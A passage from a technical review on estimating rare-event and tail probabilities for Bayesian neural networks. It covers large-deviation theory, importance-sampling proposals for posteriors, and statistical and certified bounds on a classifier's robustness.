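where $I_{\text{hid}}(\kappa)$ is the cost of giving the last hidden layer the scale $\kappa$. This cost adds up over the layers, and the minimisation chooses how to share it between them. For several inputs, $\kappa$ becomes a matrix with one entry for each pair of inputs. A Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, whereas here an unusual output comes with its own unusual kernel.

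With identity activations the cost has a closed form. After $h$ hidden layers, with the typical scale set to 1, it is

$$I_{\text{hid}}(\kappa) = \frac{h}{2}\left(g - 1 - \ln g\right), \qquad g = \kappa^{1/h}.$$

So the most likely way to reach a large scale is to inflate every layer by the same factor $g$. Minimising over $g$ gives $g^{h+1} - g^h = t^2$, which we can use to calculate the rates below.

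| Hidden layers | Rate at $t = 0.5$ | Factor per layer | Rate at $t = 2$ | Factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian limit | 0.125 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 1.16 | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 1.30 |

Depth makes large outputs much more likely, because modest increases in scale at several layers multiply. With $h$ hidden layers, the rate grows like $t^{2/(h+1)}$ for large $t$, which is linear for one hidden layer and slower for deeper networks.

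For other activations, Cramér's theorem on averages of independent variables gives each layer's term in the rate as the maximum over $\lambda$ of $\lambda\kappa' - \ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\sigma(z)^2}$, where $z$ is the Gaussian input to a unit and $\kappa'$ is the layer's new scale. The maximizing $\lambda$ also gives a proposal, which multiplies the density of each unit's input by $e^{\lambda\sigma(z)^2}$ and normalizes the result. For the identity activation, this proposal is a wider normal distribution. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, scaled so that the output variance is 1, the rates are 0.102 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.84 at $t = 2$, lower than for the identity. The proposal for $t = 0.5$ widens only the positive side of each unit's input, increasing that side's mean square by a third, and makes 54% of the units active instead of half.

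For a single input, the proposal needs far fewer random numbers than the network has weights. Given the scale of one layer, the inputs to the next layer's units are independent Gaussians, so each draw uses $n$ random numbers per hidden layer of width $n$. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, that is 300 random numbers, compared with more than 20,000 weights.

### Heavier tails at fixed width

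Mathematicians knew before the rate functions that depth makes the tail heavier. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) found upper bounds on the tails of hidden units that become weaker with each layer. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks. With Gaussian weights, the tail of a unit in layer $\ell$, before its activation, falls like

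$$e^{-x^{2/\ell}\,s(x)},$$

where $s$ varies more slowly than any power of $x$. The first layer is Gaussian, the second has an exponential tail, and the fourth falls like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$. The output of a network with one hidden layer counts as layer 2, which agrees with the example.

The exponent $2/\ell$ is the same at every finite width, so width can affect the tail only through $s(x)$. The theorem does not specify $s(x)$, so it cannot give a probability. Vladimirova and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a million draws from a network with four hidden layers of four units. The slopes of the simulated tails appear to match the theoretical lines, although the researchers chose the lines' vertical position by hand.

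Noci and colleagues found the exact density of the output for ReLU networks with Gaussian weights. They also derived the kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. For $L$ layers of weights and width $m$ it is

$$3\left(1+\frac{5}{m}\right)^{L-1}.$$

At width 100, the output's kurtosis is 3.15 with two layers of weights, 4.7 with ten and 33 with fifty, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. So a network with many units per layer may still be far from Gaussian if it is also very deep. When depth grows in proportion to width, the output's moments approach those of a normal variable multiplied by an independent lognormal one. In simulations at width 100, this distribution closely matched the network's output at depths up to 50. But each simulation used 10,000 draws, too few to check the match reliably for probabilities below about 0.03%.

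### Tests at finite width

Papagiannouli and colleagues compared their rate function with plain Monte Carlo estimates for networks with one hidden layer of $n = 32$, $64$, $128$ or $256$ units. They drew ten million networks at each width, computed the fraction $\hat p$ whose output exceeded $t\sqrt{n}$, and plotted $-\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\hat p$ against $t$. As the width increased, the curves moved towards the rate function.

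This supports the scaling, but it tests the rare tail only weakly at the larger widths. Ten million draws cannot measure probabilities much below $10^{-7}$, and that probability corresponds to a measured rate of 0.5 at width 32 but only 0.063 at width 256. In the $v \cdot w$ example at width 256, the threshold with probability $10^{-7}$ has a rate of 0.053 and a Gaussian rate of 0.055. The measured rate is higher than both because it includes the factors in front of the exponential, which affect it more at this width than the difference between the two theories does.

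They also derived a rate function for the posterior by adding the training loss to the prior's rate. For the loss to matter at this scale, they multiply it by the width. With squared error, the result is

$$n \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f}{\sqrt{n}} - y\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(f - \sqrt{n}\,y\right)^2,$$

so their posterior is the ordinary one for data whose labels are $\sqrt{n}$ times larger. In their experiment, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units learns a step from 0 to 1 from six training points. In terms of the network's own output, the step is from 0 to 11.3.

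At a test input outside the training range, samples from this posterior had mean 1.94 and standard deviation 0.19, close to the predicted most likely value. With the ordinary loss, the standard deviation was 1.98. Most of this difference arises because the 0.19 is for the output divided by $\sqrt{128}$, and undoing the division gives 2.1. The experiment supports the predicted centre of the posterior but did not measure any tail probability.

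*Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli, 2026) shows that, with an ordinary likelihood, the rate function of the hidden-layer covariances is the same under the posterior as under the prior. A fixed number of observations changes the log-probability of a kernel by an amount that becomes negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows. At practical widths, though, that amount can still change a probability by a large factor, and posterior sampling has its own conditions on dimension.

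### Which networks the theorems cover

*Large and moderate deviations for Gaussian neural networks* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi, 2025) proved the first large-deviation theorems for deep networks. They covered bounded, continuous activations, and ReLU only for a single input. *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Vogel, 2024) extended the result to any finite set of inputs and to activations that grow at most linearly, which include nearly all those in common use. The weights must be independent Gaussians with variance inversely proportional to the width of the previous layer. If the hidden layers grow at different speeds, the narrowest one determines the exponent. For activations that grow faster than linearly, probabilities no longer fall exponentially in the width.

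The 2026 theorem of Macci and colleagues also fills a gap in Vogel's proof. It holds for all Lipschitz activations (those with bounded slope) and for the whole output function on a closed and bounded region of inputs. It therefore covers events that no finite set of inputs can describe, such as the largest output in the region passing a threshold. Bassetti and colleagues prove a similar result for convolutional networks as the number of channels grows, with the image size, depth and number of inputs fixed. Their result allows the usual kinds of pooling and padding if the activation is Lipschitz.

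These theorems help in choosing a proposal because they show which hidden-layer scales make a large output most likely, but they do not prove that an estimator built on those scales is accurate. Even logarithmic efficiency can fail if two different kernels have nearly the same rate-function value and the proposal covers only one of them. In the $v \cdot w$ example, the integral over $\kappa$ shows directly whether the estimator is accurate. For a deep network with a nonlinear activation, checking this requires a separate proof, or a comparison with plain Monte Carlo at a threshold low enough that some samples exceed it.

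## Posterior tails: a tail-matching proposal for Bayesian neural networks

Once there are training data, the target is the posterior, which is harder to handle than the prior. Since $p(D)$ is usually unknown, we have to work with the product of likelihood and prior,

$$\tilde\pi(\theta) = p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta),$$

and we know the importance weights only up to a constant factor. The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes.

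Some of these modes do little harm because they are equivalent copies of one another. We can reorder the hidden units, or flip the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, without changing the output, so a layer of 100 such units gives each mode about $10^{188}$ equivalent copies. The event depends only on the output, so it has the same probability within every copy, and a sampler that fully covers one copy can still estimate $p$ correctly. Modes that represent different functions are a problem because the event may be much more likely in one than in the others.

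### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Self-normalised importance sampling removes the unknown constant by dividing by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}_A(\theta_i)\,w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde\pi(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}, \qquad \theta_i \sim q.$$

Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so $p(D)$ drops out. But the denominator adds noise of its own. For large $N$ the relative variance is approximately

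$$\frac{1}{N p^2}\int \frac{\pi(\theta)^2}{q(\theta)}\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}_A(\theta) - p\bigr)^2\,d\theta.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best proposal is proportional to $\pi\,|\mathbf{1}_A - p|$. The second factor equals $1-p$ inside the event and $p$ outside, so the two regions get equal mass, $p(1-p)$ each, before normalisation. Exactly half the draws should therefore fall in the event, and the relative variance is then

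$$\frac{\bigl(2p(1-p)\bigr)^2}{N p^2} = \frac{4(1-p)^2}{N} \approx \frac{4}{N}.$$

Even with the best possible proposal, reaching a relative error of 10% takes at least 400 draws and reaching 1% takes at least 40,000, whereas ordinary importance sampling has no such minimum.

If a share $s$ of the draws falls in the event, and the proposal is proportional to the posterior inside the event and also outside it, the relative variance is $(1-p)^2/(s(1-s)N)$. This is about $11/N$ at $s = 0.9$ and $101/N$ at $s = 0.99$. Setting $s = 1$ gives the zero-variance proposal, which is useless here because every draw falls in the event and the estimate is always 1. The fitting algorithms described earlier all aim at this proposal, so they cannot simply be combined with self-normalisation.

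### One proposal for each integral

The floor disappears if the numerator and the denominator get separate proposals. Cui, Dolgov and Scheichl (2022), in *Deep Importance Sampling Using Tensor Trains*, write the posterior probability as a ratio of two integrals,

$$p = \frac{\int_A \tilde\pi(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int \tilde\pi(\theta)\,d\theta},$$

and estimate each by ordinary importance sampling. The numerator's proposal $q_1$ should resemble the posterior restricted to the event, and the denominator's proposal $q_2$ should resemble the whole posterior. With independent draws, $N$ from each, the relative variance is approximately

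$$\frac{\chi^2(\pi_A \,\|\, q_1) + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, q_2)}{N},$$

which goes to zero as both fits improve. The ratio is slightly biased, by a fraction of about $\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, q_2)/N$. Both proposals need a density with a known normalising constant, and they must cover the same symmetric copies. If $q_1$ covers one copy and $q_2$ covers two, the estimate will be half the true value.

Cui and colleagues build their proposals from tensor trains, which approximate the square root of a density by a product of small matrices, one for each coordinate. Squaring the product keeps the density non-negative, and the normalising constant is computed from a series of one-dimensional integrals. Because a concentrated density is hard to fit in one step, the algorithm starts from a weakened likelihood and a smoothed event and sharpens both in stages.

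The main test is an epidemic model with an unknown infection rate and recovery rate in each region. The event is that infections in one region exceed a limit, given noisy case counts. With three regions (six parameters), the tensor trains gave an estimate of $3.38 \times 10^{-4}$ with a spread of 0.33% between runs, using about 20,000 draws. Self-normalised sampling could not achieve a spread below 1.4% with that many draws. Even with two regions and a million draws per round, cross-entropy fitting of a four-component mixture gave $6.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with a spread of more than half that value, while the tensor trains gave $8.27 \times 10^{-5}$. In further tests with up to 15 regions (30 parameters), the posterior probability was below $10^{-6}$, and the number of density evaluations grew linearly with the dimension.

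*Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions* (Tyagi, de Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of proposal to estimate the probability that a fibre composite fails, given a few strain measurements, and obtains low-variance estimates in up to 150 dimensions. The neural network in this work is only a fast substitute for a simulation of the material. Its weights are fixed, and the posterior is over the material's properties.

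The number of density evaluations grows only linearly with the number of coordinates, but it is still large for a network's weights. With the epidemic test's settings (17 grid points per coordinate, matrices of size 7 and 13 stages), the 22,308 weights of the strain-field network would take about 240 million density evaluations, each requiring a pass over all the training data. This count assumes that matrices of size 7 are large enough. They may not be, because the size needed depends on how strongly the coordinates interact, and weights in successive layers multiply one another.

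### Flattening the posterior

Martin Chak takes a different approach in *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling*. Instead of fitting a proposal, he modifies the posterior so that its modes disappear. Let $U(\theta) = -\ln\tilde\pi(\theta)$, so that low values of $U$ mean high posterior density. The proposal is

$$q(\theta) \propto e^{-T(U(\theta))}, \qquad T(U) = \begin{cases} M + 1 & \text{if } U \leq M, \\ U & \text{if } U \geq M + 2, \end{cases}$$

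with a smooth curve in between. Wherever $U$ is below the level $M$, the proposal is flat, and all the modes there merge into one plateau. Where $U$ is above $M + 2$, the proposal is proportional to the posterior. The proposal therefore matches the posterior's tails in weight space, where the density is low, which are not necessarily the weights that give an extreme output. Self-normalised weights correct for the flattening.

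Three constants describe the posterior (here $L$ is a curvature, not the load limit). Outside a ball of radius $R$ around the origin, $U$ must rise above its minimum by at least $\tfrac{m}{2}(|\theta| - R)^2$. Everywhere, it may exceed its minimum by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}|\theta - \theta_0|^2$ for some point $\theta_0$ in the ball. So the posterior has Gaussian-like tails, but inside the ball it can have any number of modes. Chak sets $M = U(0) + 2LR^2$, which is high enough to flatten the whole ball. If

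$$\sqrt{L}\,R\left(1 + \frac{L}{m}\right) \leq \frac{\sqrt{d-1}}{10},$$

then $\rho = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, q)$ is below a constant that does not depend on the dimension. From eight dimensions upwards, the bound works out to $2e$, or about 5.4. With $N$ independent draws from the proposal, the mean-squared error is at most $4\rho/N$ for the posterior mean of any quantity between $-1$ and 1.

The condition gets easier to satisfy as $d$ grows, because a ball of fixed radius contains less of the probability. The chance that a standard normal draw lies within $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}$ of the origin, half the typical distance, is 22% in two dimensions and about $10^{-15}$ in 100. The density is higher at a mode inside the ball, but the limit $L$ on how fast $U$ can rise also limits the mode's height, and the density cannot make up for the lost volume. With $L = m = 1$ and 22,308 weights, the condition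 allows a radius of 7.5, while typical draws lie about 150 from the origin.

Large radii are hopeless for any method. To show this, Chak uses a stricter setting in which the curvature of $U$ is at most $L$ in size everywhere and at least $m$ outside the ball. If

$$\sqrt{L}\,R \geq 208\sqrt{d\,\ln(1 + L/m)}$$

and $L/m$ is large enough, then for every algorithm there is a posterior on which it fails unless it evaluates $U$ at least about $1.08^d/(5\sqrt{d})$ times. That is only about 50 evaluations in 100 dimensions, but $10^{32}$ in 1,000. The counterexample combines a wide Gaussian with a narrow one that holds at least a quarter of the probability. The narrow one lies at a distance proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, in one of exponentially many possible directions, and an algorithm has no way to find it except by searching.

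In the same setting, the flattened proposal has $\rho \leq 26$ and no separate modes if $7\sqrt{L}\,R(1+L/m)^{3/2} \leq \sqrt{d-1}$. Known algorithms can then sample it in polynomial time. Both thresholds for $R$ grow like $\sqrt{d}$, so no method can improve on that rate. But the lower bound applies only when $L/m$ is above about 5,300, where the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than a billion. The theorems don't cover values of $R$ between them.

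Without the stricter curvature condition, a small $\rho$ does not make the posterior tractable. Chak constructs posteriors with a single minimum and $R = 0$, for which the bound $\rho \leq 5.4$ holds trivially. Flattening changes almost nothing because these posteriors have no extra modes. Yet at least half the probability lies in a narrow cone of directions, and in 1,000 dimensions any algorithm needs about 40 billion evaluations on some posterior of this kind. The difficulty is then in drawing from the proposal rather than in the importance weights.

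### What the conditions mean for a network

Chak applies the theorem to classifiers with a softmax output, which turns the last layer's values into probabilities for $I$ classes. The input features, and the activations of all units that feed the output layer, must stay between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. Tanh satisfies this bound with $\sigma = 1$, but ReLU does not and can be used only in earlier layers. The weights of the output layer must be separate variables, with no sharing. All weights have the same Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$. These conditions rule out the regression networks for turbine loads and strain fields.

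The likelihood also differs from the usual one, because Chak divides the log-likelihood by the number of training examples. Let $B$ be the total weight of the data, which is 1 in his result and equals the number of examples in an ordinary posterior. His derivation carries over to other values of $B$, and for a network without fixed biases the condition becomes

$$40e\left(2\sqrt{B\ln I} + B\,\tau\sqrt{2(n\sigma^2+1)}\right)^2 \leq d - 1,$$

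where $n$ is the number of units connected to the output layer. When it holds, $\rho$ is at most about 13.

The example network classifies 784-pixel images into 10 classes and has three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. The first row of the table is for this network with $\tau^2 = 1$ and $B = 1$, and each other row changes one thing.

| | Weights in the network | Weights required |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99,710 | 32,300 |
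| One hidden layer | 79,510 | 32,300 |
| 12 inputs instead of 784 | 22,510 | 32,300 |
| Width 1,000 | 2.8 million | 248,000 |
| Prior variance 10 | 99,710 | 250,000 |
| Two examples at full weight | 99,710 | 116,000 |
| 60,000 examples at full weight | 99,710 | 79 trillion |

Depth helps because each extra layer adds weights without changing the requirement. Increasing the width $n$ raises both the number of weights and the requirement, but in a network with several hidden layers the number of weights grows like $n^2$ and the requirement only like $n$. For large $n$, a network of constant width satisfies the condition if it has more than about $217\,\tau^2$ hidden units after the first hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the number of inputs plus the number of classes has to exceed roughly the same figure.

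The data are the main obstacle. With $B = 1$, the whole training set has the influence of a single example. If each example has full weight, the condition allows the original network only one training example. Reducing the prior variance to 0.01 raises the limit to 13 examples. Chak notes that his condition does not depend on the size of the data set, but this is true only because of the averaging. The probability of an event under the averaged posterior can be very different from its probability under the ordinary posterior.

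### Rare events under the flattened proposal

Suppose the event has probability $p = 10^{-4}$ under the averaged posterior of the original network. The bound $4\rho/N$ applies to the absolute squared error. With $\rho = 13$ and a million draws, the bound limits the root-mean-squared error to 0.0072, or 72 times $p$. Guaranteeing a 10% relative error would take $52/10^{-10}$, or 520 billion draws, while plain Monte Carlo needs a million independent draws from the posterior. In general, the bound requires $4\rho/p$ times as many draws as plain Monte Carlo.

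The bound is pessimistic here because the proposal is nearly identical to the target. For this network $M = U(0) = \ln 10$, and $U$ is at least $|\theta|^2/2$, so the plateau lies within 2.2 of the origin, while typical draws have $|\theta| \approx 316$. The probability of drawing a point on the plateau is below $10^{-100{,}000}$, so in any realistic run all the weights are equal. The estimator then just counts hits and needs the same million draws as plain Monte Carlo.

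More generally, if the posterior probability of the region with $U < M + 2$ is $f$, flattening raises the probability of any event by at most a factor of $1/(1-f)$. Chak's condition makes this region unimportant, so a rare event stays rare under the proposal. Flattening could still help a sampler that would otherwise get stuck in a mode near the origin, but Chak reports no experiments and says it is uncertain whether the network proposal can be sampled in polynomial time.

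With an ordinary likelihood and 60,000 examples, the flattening would have a large but unwanted effect. An untrained network with all weights at zero has $U(0) = 60{,}000 \ln 10 \approx 138{,}000$. A typical posterior draw with an average loss of 0.1 and weights about as large as under the prior has $U \approx 56{,}000$, far below $M$. The plateau would therefore cover the region that holds nearly all the posterior probability. Most of the plateau's volume is near its outer edge, where networks have much lower posterior density, so a few draws would carry nearly all the weight.

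The flattened distribution also cannot serve as the denominator's proposal in the method of Cui and colleagues, because its own normalising constant is unknown.

### Moving a wide posterior back to the prior

Another way to deal with the posterior is to change variables so that it resembles the prior. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* that a data-dependent change of variables makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior vanish as the width grows. They used the new variables for Markov chain Monte Carlo, which then mixes faster in wider networks.

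The idea is easiest to see with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ on the labels $y$. Let $w$ be the hidden weights, let $v$ be the output weights with a standard normal prior, and let $\Phi_w$ be the matrix of hidden-unit outputs on the training inputs, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Given $w$, the network is linear in $v$, so the posterior of $v$ is normal with a known mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$. In terms of $u = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}(v - \mu_w)$, the posterior density is

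$$p(w)\;\mathcal{N}(u;\,0,\,I)\;\frac{\mathcal{N}(y;\,0,\,\Phi_w\Phi_w^\top + s^2 I)}{p(D)}.$$

The first two factors are the prior. In the third, $\Phi_w\Phi_w^\top$ approaches the fixed kernel of the Gaussian-process limit as the network gets wider, so the fraction approaches 1.

For rare events, this suggests drawing the hidden weights from the prior, weighting them by the third factor, and calculating the event's probability given $w$ from the normal distribution of the output. In the earlier example $f = v \cdot w/\sqrt{n}$ at width 100, if one measurement of $f$ with noise variance 1 gives the value 1, the wide-limit posterior of $f$ is normal with mean and variance 0.5, so $P(f > 4)$ is $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$. Integrating numerically over the hidden-layer scale gives a true value of $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$, so the wide-limit value is about a third too low. The weighted estimator would reach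 10% relative error with about 130 draws, compared with 180 million for plain Monte Carlo from the posterior.

More data make this harder. For $J$ uncorrelated training inputs, little noise and identity activations, the logarithm of the third factor varies between draws by roughly $J/\sqrt{2n}$. To keep this variation near 1, the width $n$ has to grow like the square of the number of examples, reaching about 500,000 for 1,000 examples.

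Even without a change of variables, the original weights can also look as if they follow the prior. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that when a network has many more units than necessary, its individual weights have posteriors close to their priors. Their simplest example is a linear network whose slope is a sum of products $w_{1,j}w_{2,j}$ over $M$ hidden units. If the data fix the slope at $\beta$, each weight's variance is within a term of order $1/M^2$ of its prior value, and the two weights of a unit have a covariance of only $\beta/M$.

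However, these small dependencies determine the output. With $M = 100$, $\beta = 1$ and a prior variance of 1, the correlation within each pair is only about 0.01, but the slope is fixed at 1, while under the prior it has a standard deviation of 10. A proposal that matched each weight's marginal distribution but treated the weights as independent would lose almost all the information in the data.

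### Adapting proposals to a network posterior

In *Efficient Bayes Inference in Neural Networks through Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Huang, Chouzenoux and colleagues (2022) fit proposals directly to the posterior over a network's weights. Their algorithm, PMCnet, starts from the weights found by ordinary training and typically uses 50 Gaussian proposals.

1. Draw 100 weight vectors from each proposal.
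2. Divide $\tilde\pi$ at each draw by the density of the whole mixture to get its importance weight.
3. For each proposal, pick one of its own draws at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. Move the proposal's mean to this draw and then a step uphill along the gradient of $\ln\tilde\pi$.
5. Update its covariance from the weighted draws, and repeat.

Because each proposal keeps one of its own draws, the mixture cannot collapse onto a single mode in one round. A lighter version for larger networks uses diagonal covariances and processes the training data in small batches when it moves the means.

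In a controlled test with 16 weights and 1,600 training examples, PMCnet classified 89% of the test examples correctly. Removing the gradient step made the results clearly worse, while adapting the covariance improved them slightly. Huang and colleagues score the method by classification accuracy, related measures and squared error, which depend mainly on the bulk of the posterior. The last round leaves 5,000 weighted draws. Even if these were independent and equally weighted, finding no hits among them would only give an upper bound of 0.06% on an event's probability.

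To aim PMCnet at a rare event, one could multiply $\tilde\pi$ by a smoothed indicator of the event, as Cui and colleagues do for the numerator, and estimate the denominator with a second run. But the number of weights would be a problem even with diagonal covariances. Suppose the posterior of the strain-field network were Gaussian with independent weights, and PMCnet estimated each variance from 100 equally weighted draws per round, averaging over rounds at its usual rate. Each fitted variance would be off by about 8%. Over 22,308 weights, these errors add up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 37, so by the $e^K$ rule, importance sampling with a single proposal would need on the order of $10^{16}$ draws. This matters less for prediction, since a rough approximation to the posterior can still classify well.

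### Sampling the wrong posterior precisely

Many users avoid these difficulties by replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution. Variational methods fit one by optimisation, often with independent weights, while the Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution to the curvature at the trained weights. The replacement is easy to sample, but drawing more samples does not correct errors in its tail.

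The tail error can be enormous even if the true posterior is normal. Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The independent normal distribution that minimises the reverse divergence has the correct means but variances of only 0.19. The true probability of $a + b > 6$ is about $10^{-3}$, but the approximation gives about $10^{-22}$. For $a - b > 2$, the true probability is $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$, but the approximation gives $5.9 \times 10^{-4}$. An independent approximation can therefore underestimate or overestimate a tail probability, depending on the event.

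An approximate posterior with a small overall error can still be inaccurate in the tail, as can the Gaussian limit of a wide network. If the approximation differs from the posterior by $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in probability over all events), it can change $p$ by as much as $\varepsilon$. To guarantee an error of at most 10% at $p = 10^{-4}$, $\varepsilon$ must be at most $10^{-5}$. By Pinsker's inequality, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $2 \times 10^{-10}$ would ensure this, but no one can verify such a small value for a large network.

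Markov chain Monte Carlo targets the exact posterior and is now practical for much larger networks. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that sampling takes roughly as long as the initial training once each chain has a good starting point, and they cite image-classification experiments with up to 73 million weights. In their own comparison on a small regression task, a single chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 separately trained networks. They scored predictions by the average log density of held-out data, which is a weak test of predictions for events with a probability of one in a million.

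They also argue that samplers for large networks can skip the Metropolis–Hastings step, which corrects the error from moving in finite steps, because the error from the starting point and the limited number of samples usually matter more. This seems reasonable for a mean prediction. In a rare-event estimate, more draws reduce the sampling error but not the step-size error, and a step-size error comparable to $p$ is enough to spoil the result. For a million approximate draws and a 5% chance of failure, Chak's guarantee requires each draw's distribution to be within about $10^{-8}$ of the proposal in total variation.

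An approximate posterior can still be a useful proposal if the importance weights use the exact $\tilde\pi$ and the approximation is wide enough for them to correct the tail. The independent approximation in the two-weight example is too narrow. Along the direction in which $a$ and $b$ increase together, a normal proposal needs more than half the posterior's variance, but this one has only a tenth, so the weighted estimator for $a + b > 6$ has infinite variance.

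## The probability that a Bayesian classifier is unsafe: sampling and certified bounds

The events so far concern the output at a single input. With a classifier, we may care about a whole neighbourhood of inputs, because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can alter the network's answer. Let $x^*$ be an input, $T$ the set of inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it, and $S$ the set of outputs that give the right class. The probability that a network drawn from the posterior is unsafe is

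$$p = P_{\theta \sim \pi}\bigl(f(x,\theta) \notin S \ \text{for some } x \in T\bigr).$$

Only the weights are random in $p$. The input is the worst one in $T$, which can differ between networks. As a result, $p$ can be much larger than the probability that a random change to the input causes a misclassification. If every network in the posterior misclassifies one millionth of $T$, a random change causes a misclassification with probability $10^{-6}$, but $p$ is 1.

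### Drawing networks and checking each one

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimated this probability by plain Monte Carlo. A verifier for ordinary networks decides whether each posterior draw is unsafe, and the estimate is the unsafe fraction. By the Chernoff bound, the estimate lies within $\delta$ of $p$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$ after

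$$n > \frac{1}{2\delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

draws. For $\delta = \gamma = 0.075$, the values in their experiments, this gives 292. A bound due to Massart needs fewer draws when $p$ is near 0 or 1, for example 171 once a confidence interval puts $p$ below 0.1. Their algorithm recomputes the interval after every draw and stops as soon as either bound allows.

If $p = 10^{-6}$, nearly every run draws only safe networks. With a standard exact interval, the algorithm stops after about 94 such draws and reports an estimate of zero, with an error of at most 0.075. This guarantee is correct but nearly useless, because a Bayesian classifier with $p = 0.01$ would produce the same report 39% of the time.

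Reducing the absolute error $\delta$ sharply increases the number of draws required. At 95% confidence, the Chernoff bound requires about 18,400 draws for an error of 0.01, 1.8 million for 0.001, and $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ for $10^{-7}$, which is 10% of $p$. Massart's bound reduces this last figure to about 760 million if $p$ is roughly known, and a normal approximation gives about 400 million. Cardelli and colleagues report an average of 120 seconds per image, which is at least 0.4 seconds per draw, so 760 million draws would take about ten years for one image.

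Much of that time goes into the checks. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is safe on a region is NP-complete. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that randomly drawn weights don't always avoid the contrived cases that make the problem hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$ is added to every weight. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks, so trained ones may be easier.

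Cardelli and colleagues checked a network with 512 hidden units that tells handwritten ones from sevens, using a verification method with guarantees. The method was so slow that they let only a small patch of each image vary. For all ten digits, and for a convolutional network with 4.3 million weights that distinguishes two classes of traffic sign, they used gradient-based attacks instead. An attack can fail even when the network is unsafe, so these tests estimate the probability that the attack succeeds, which is a lower bound on $p$.

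The computed probability of safety depends on how the posterior is approximated. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, it varied smoothly as the allowed input change grew, but with dropout, which randomly switches units off, it jumped from 1 to 0.

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only when the sample size is fixed in advance, so checking it after every draw is statistically flawed. In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) instead use confidence sequences, which have a stated probability of covering the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously. Their method tracks the class probabilities averaged over the posterior at one input and stops when one class is clearly ahead. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it used an average of 48.6 draws per image and agreed with a 1,000-draw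 reference on 99.8% of images. A fixed budget needed 136 draws per image to reach the same agreement. About 10% of the images were still undecided after 200 draws.

Denoodt and Hess also give a rule for deciding whether a class probability reaches a threshold $q$. The same rule could test whether $p$ is below $q$, and it would stop early when $p$ is well above $q$. But by the rule of three, concluding that $p < q$ takes at least about $3/q$ draws, even if every network is safe.

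Another option is to measure how bad the worst outcomes are instead of how likely they are. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) samples both inputs and weights and bounds the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The error bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$. It is workable for the worst quarter of outcomes, but for the worst millionth it is a million times looser than for the average over all outcomes.

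### Adding up the probability of safe weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the statistical guarantee with one that holds with certainty. Their method proves that every network with weights in a given box is safe, instead of checking networks one at a time.

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and build a box around it, giving each weight a range in proportion to its spread.
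2. Pass the ranges of the weights and of the inputs in $T$ through the network to get a range that contains every possible output.
3. Keep the box if this range lies inside $S$.
4. Repeat, and add up the posterior probability of the boxes, without counting overlaps twice.

For an approximate posterior with independent Gaussian weights of mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the probability of a box is a product. With disjoint boxes whose sides run from $l_{ij}$ to $u_{ij}$, the bound is

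$$1 - p \;\geq\; \sum_i \prod_j \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. It holds with certainty for that posterior, however the boxes were chosen.

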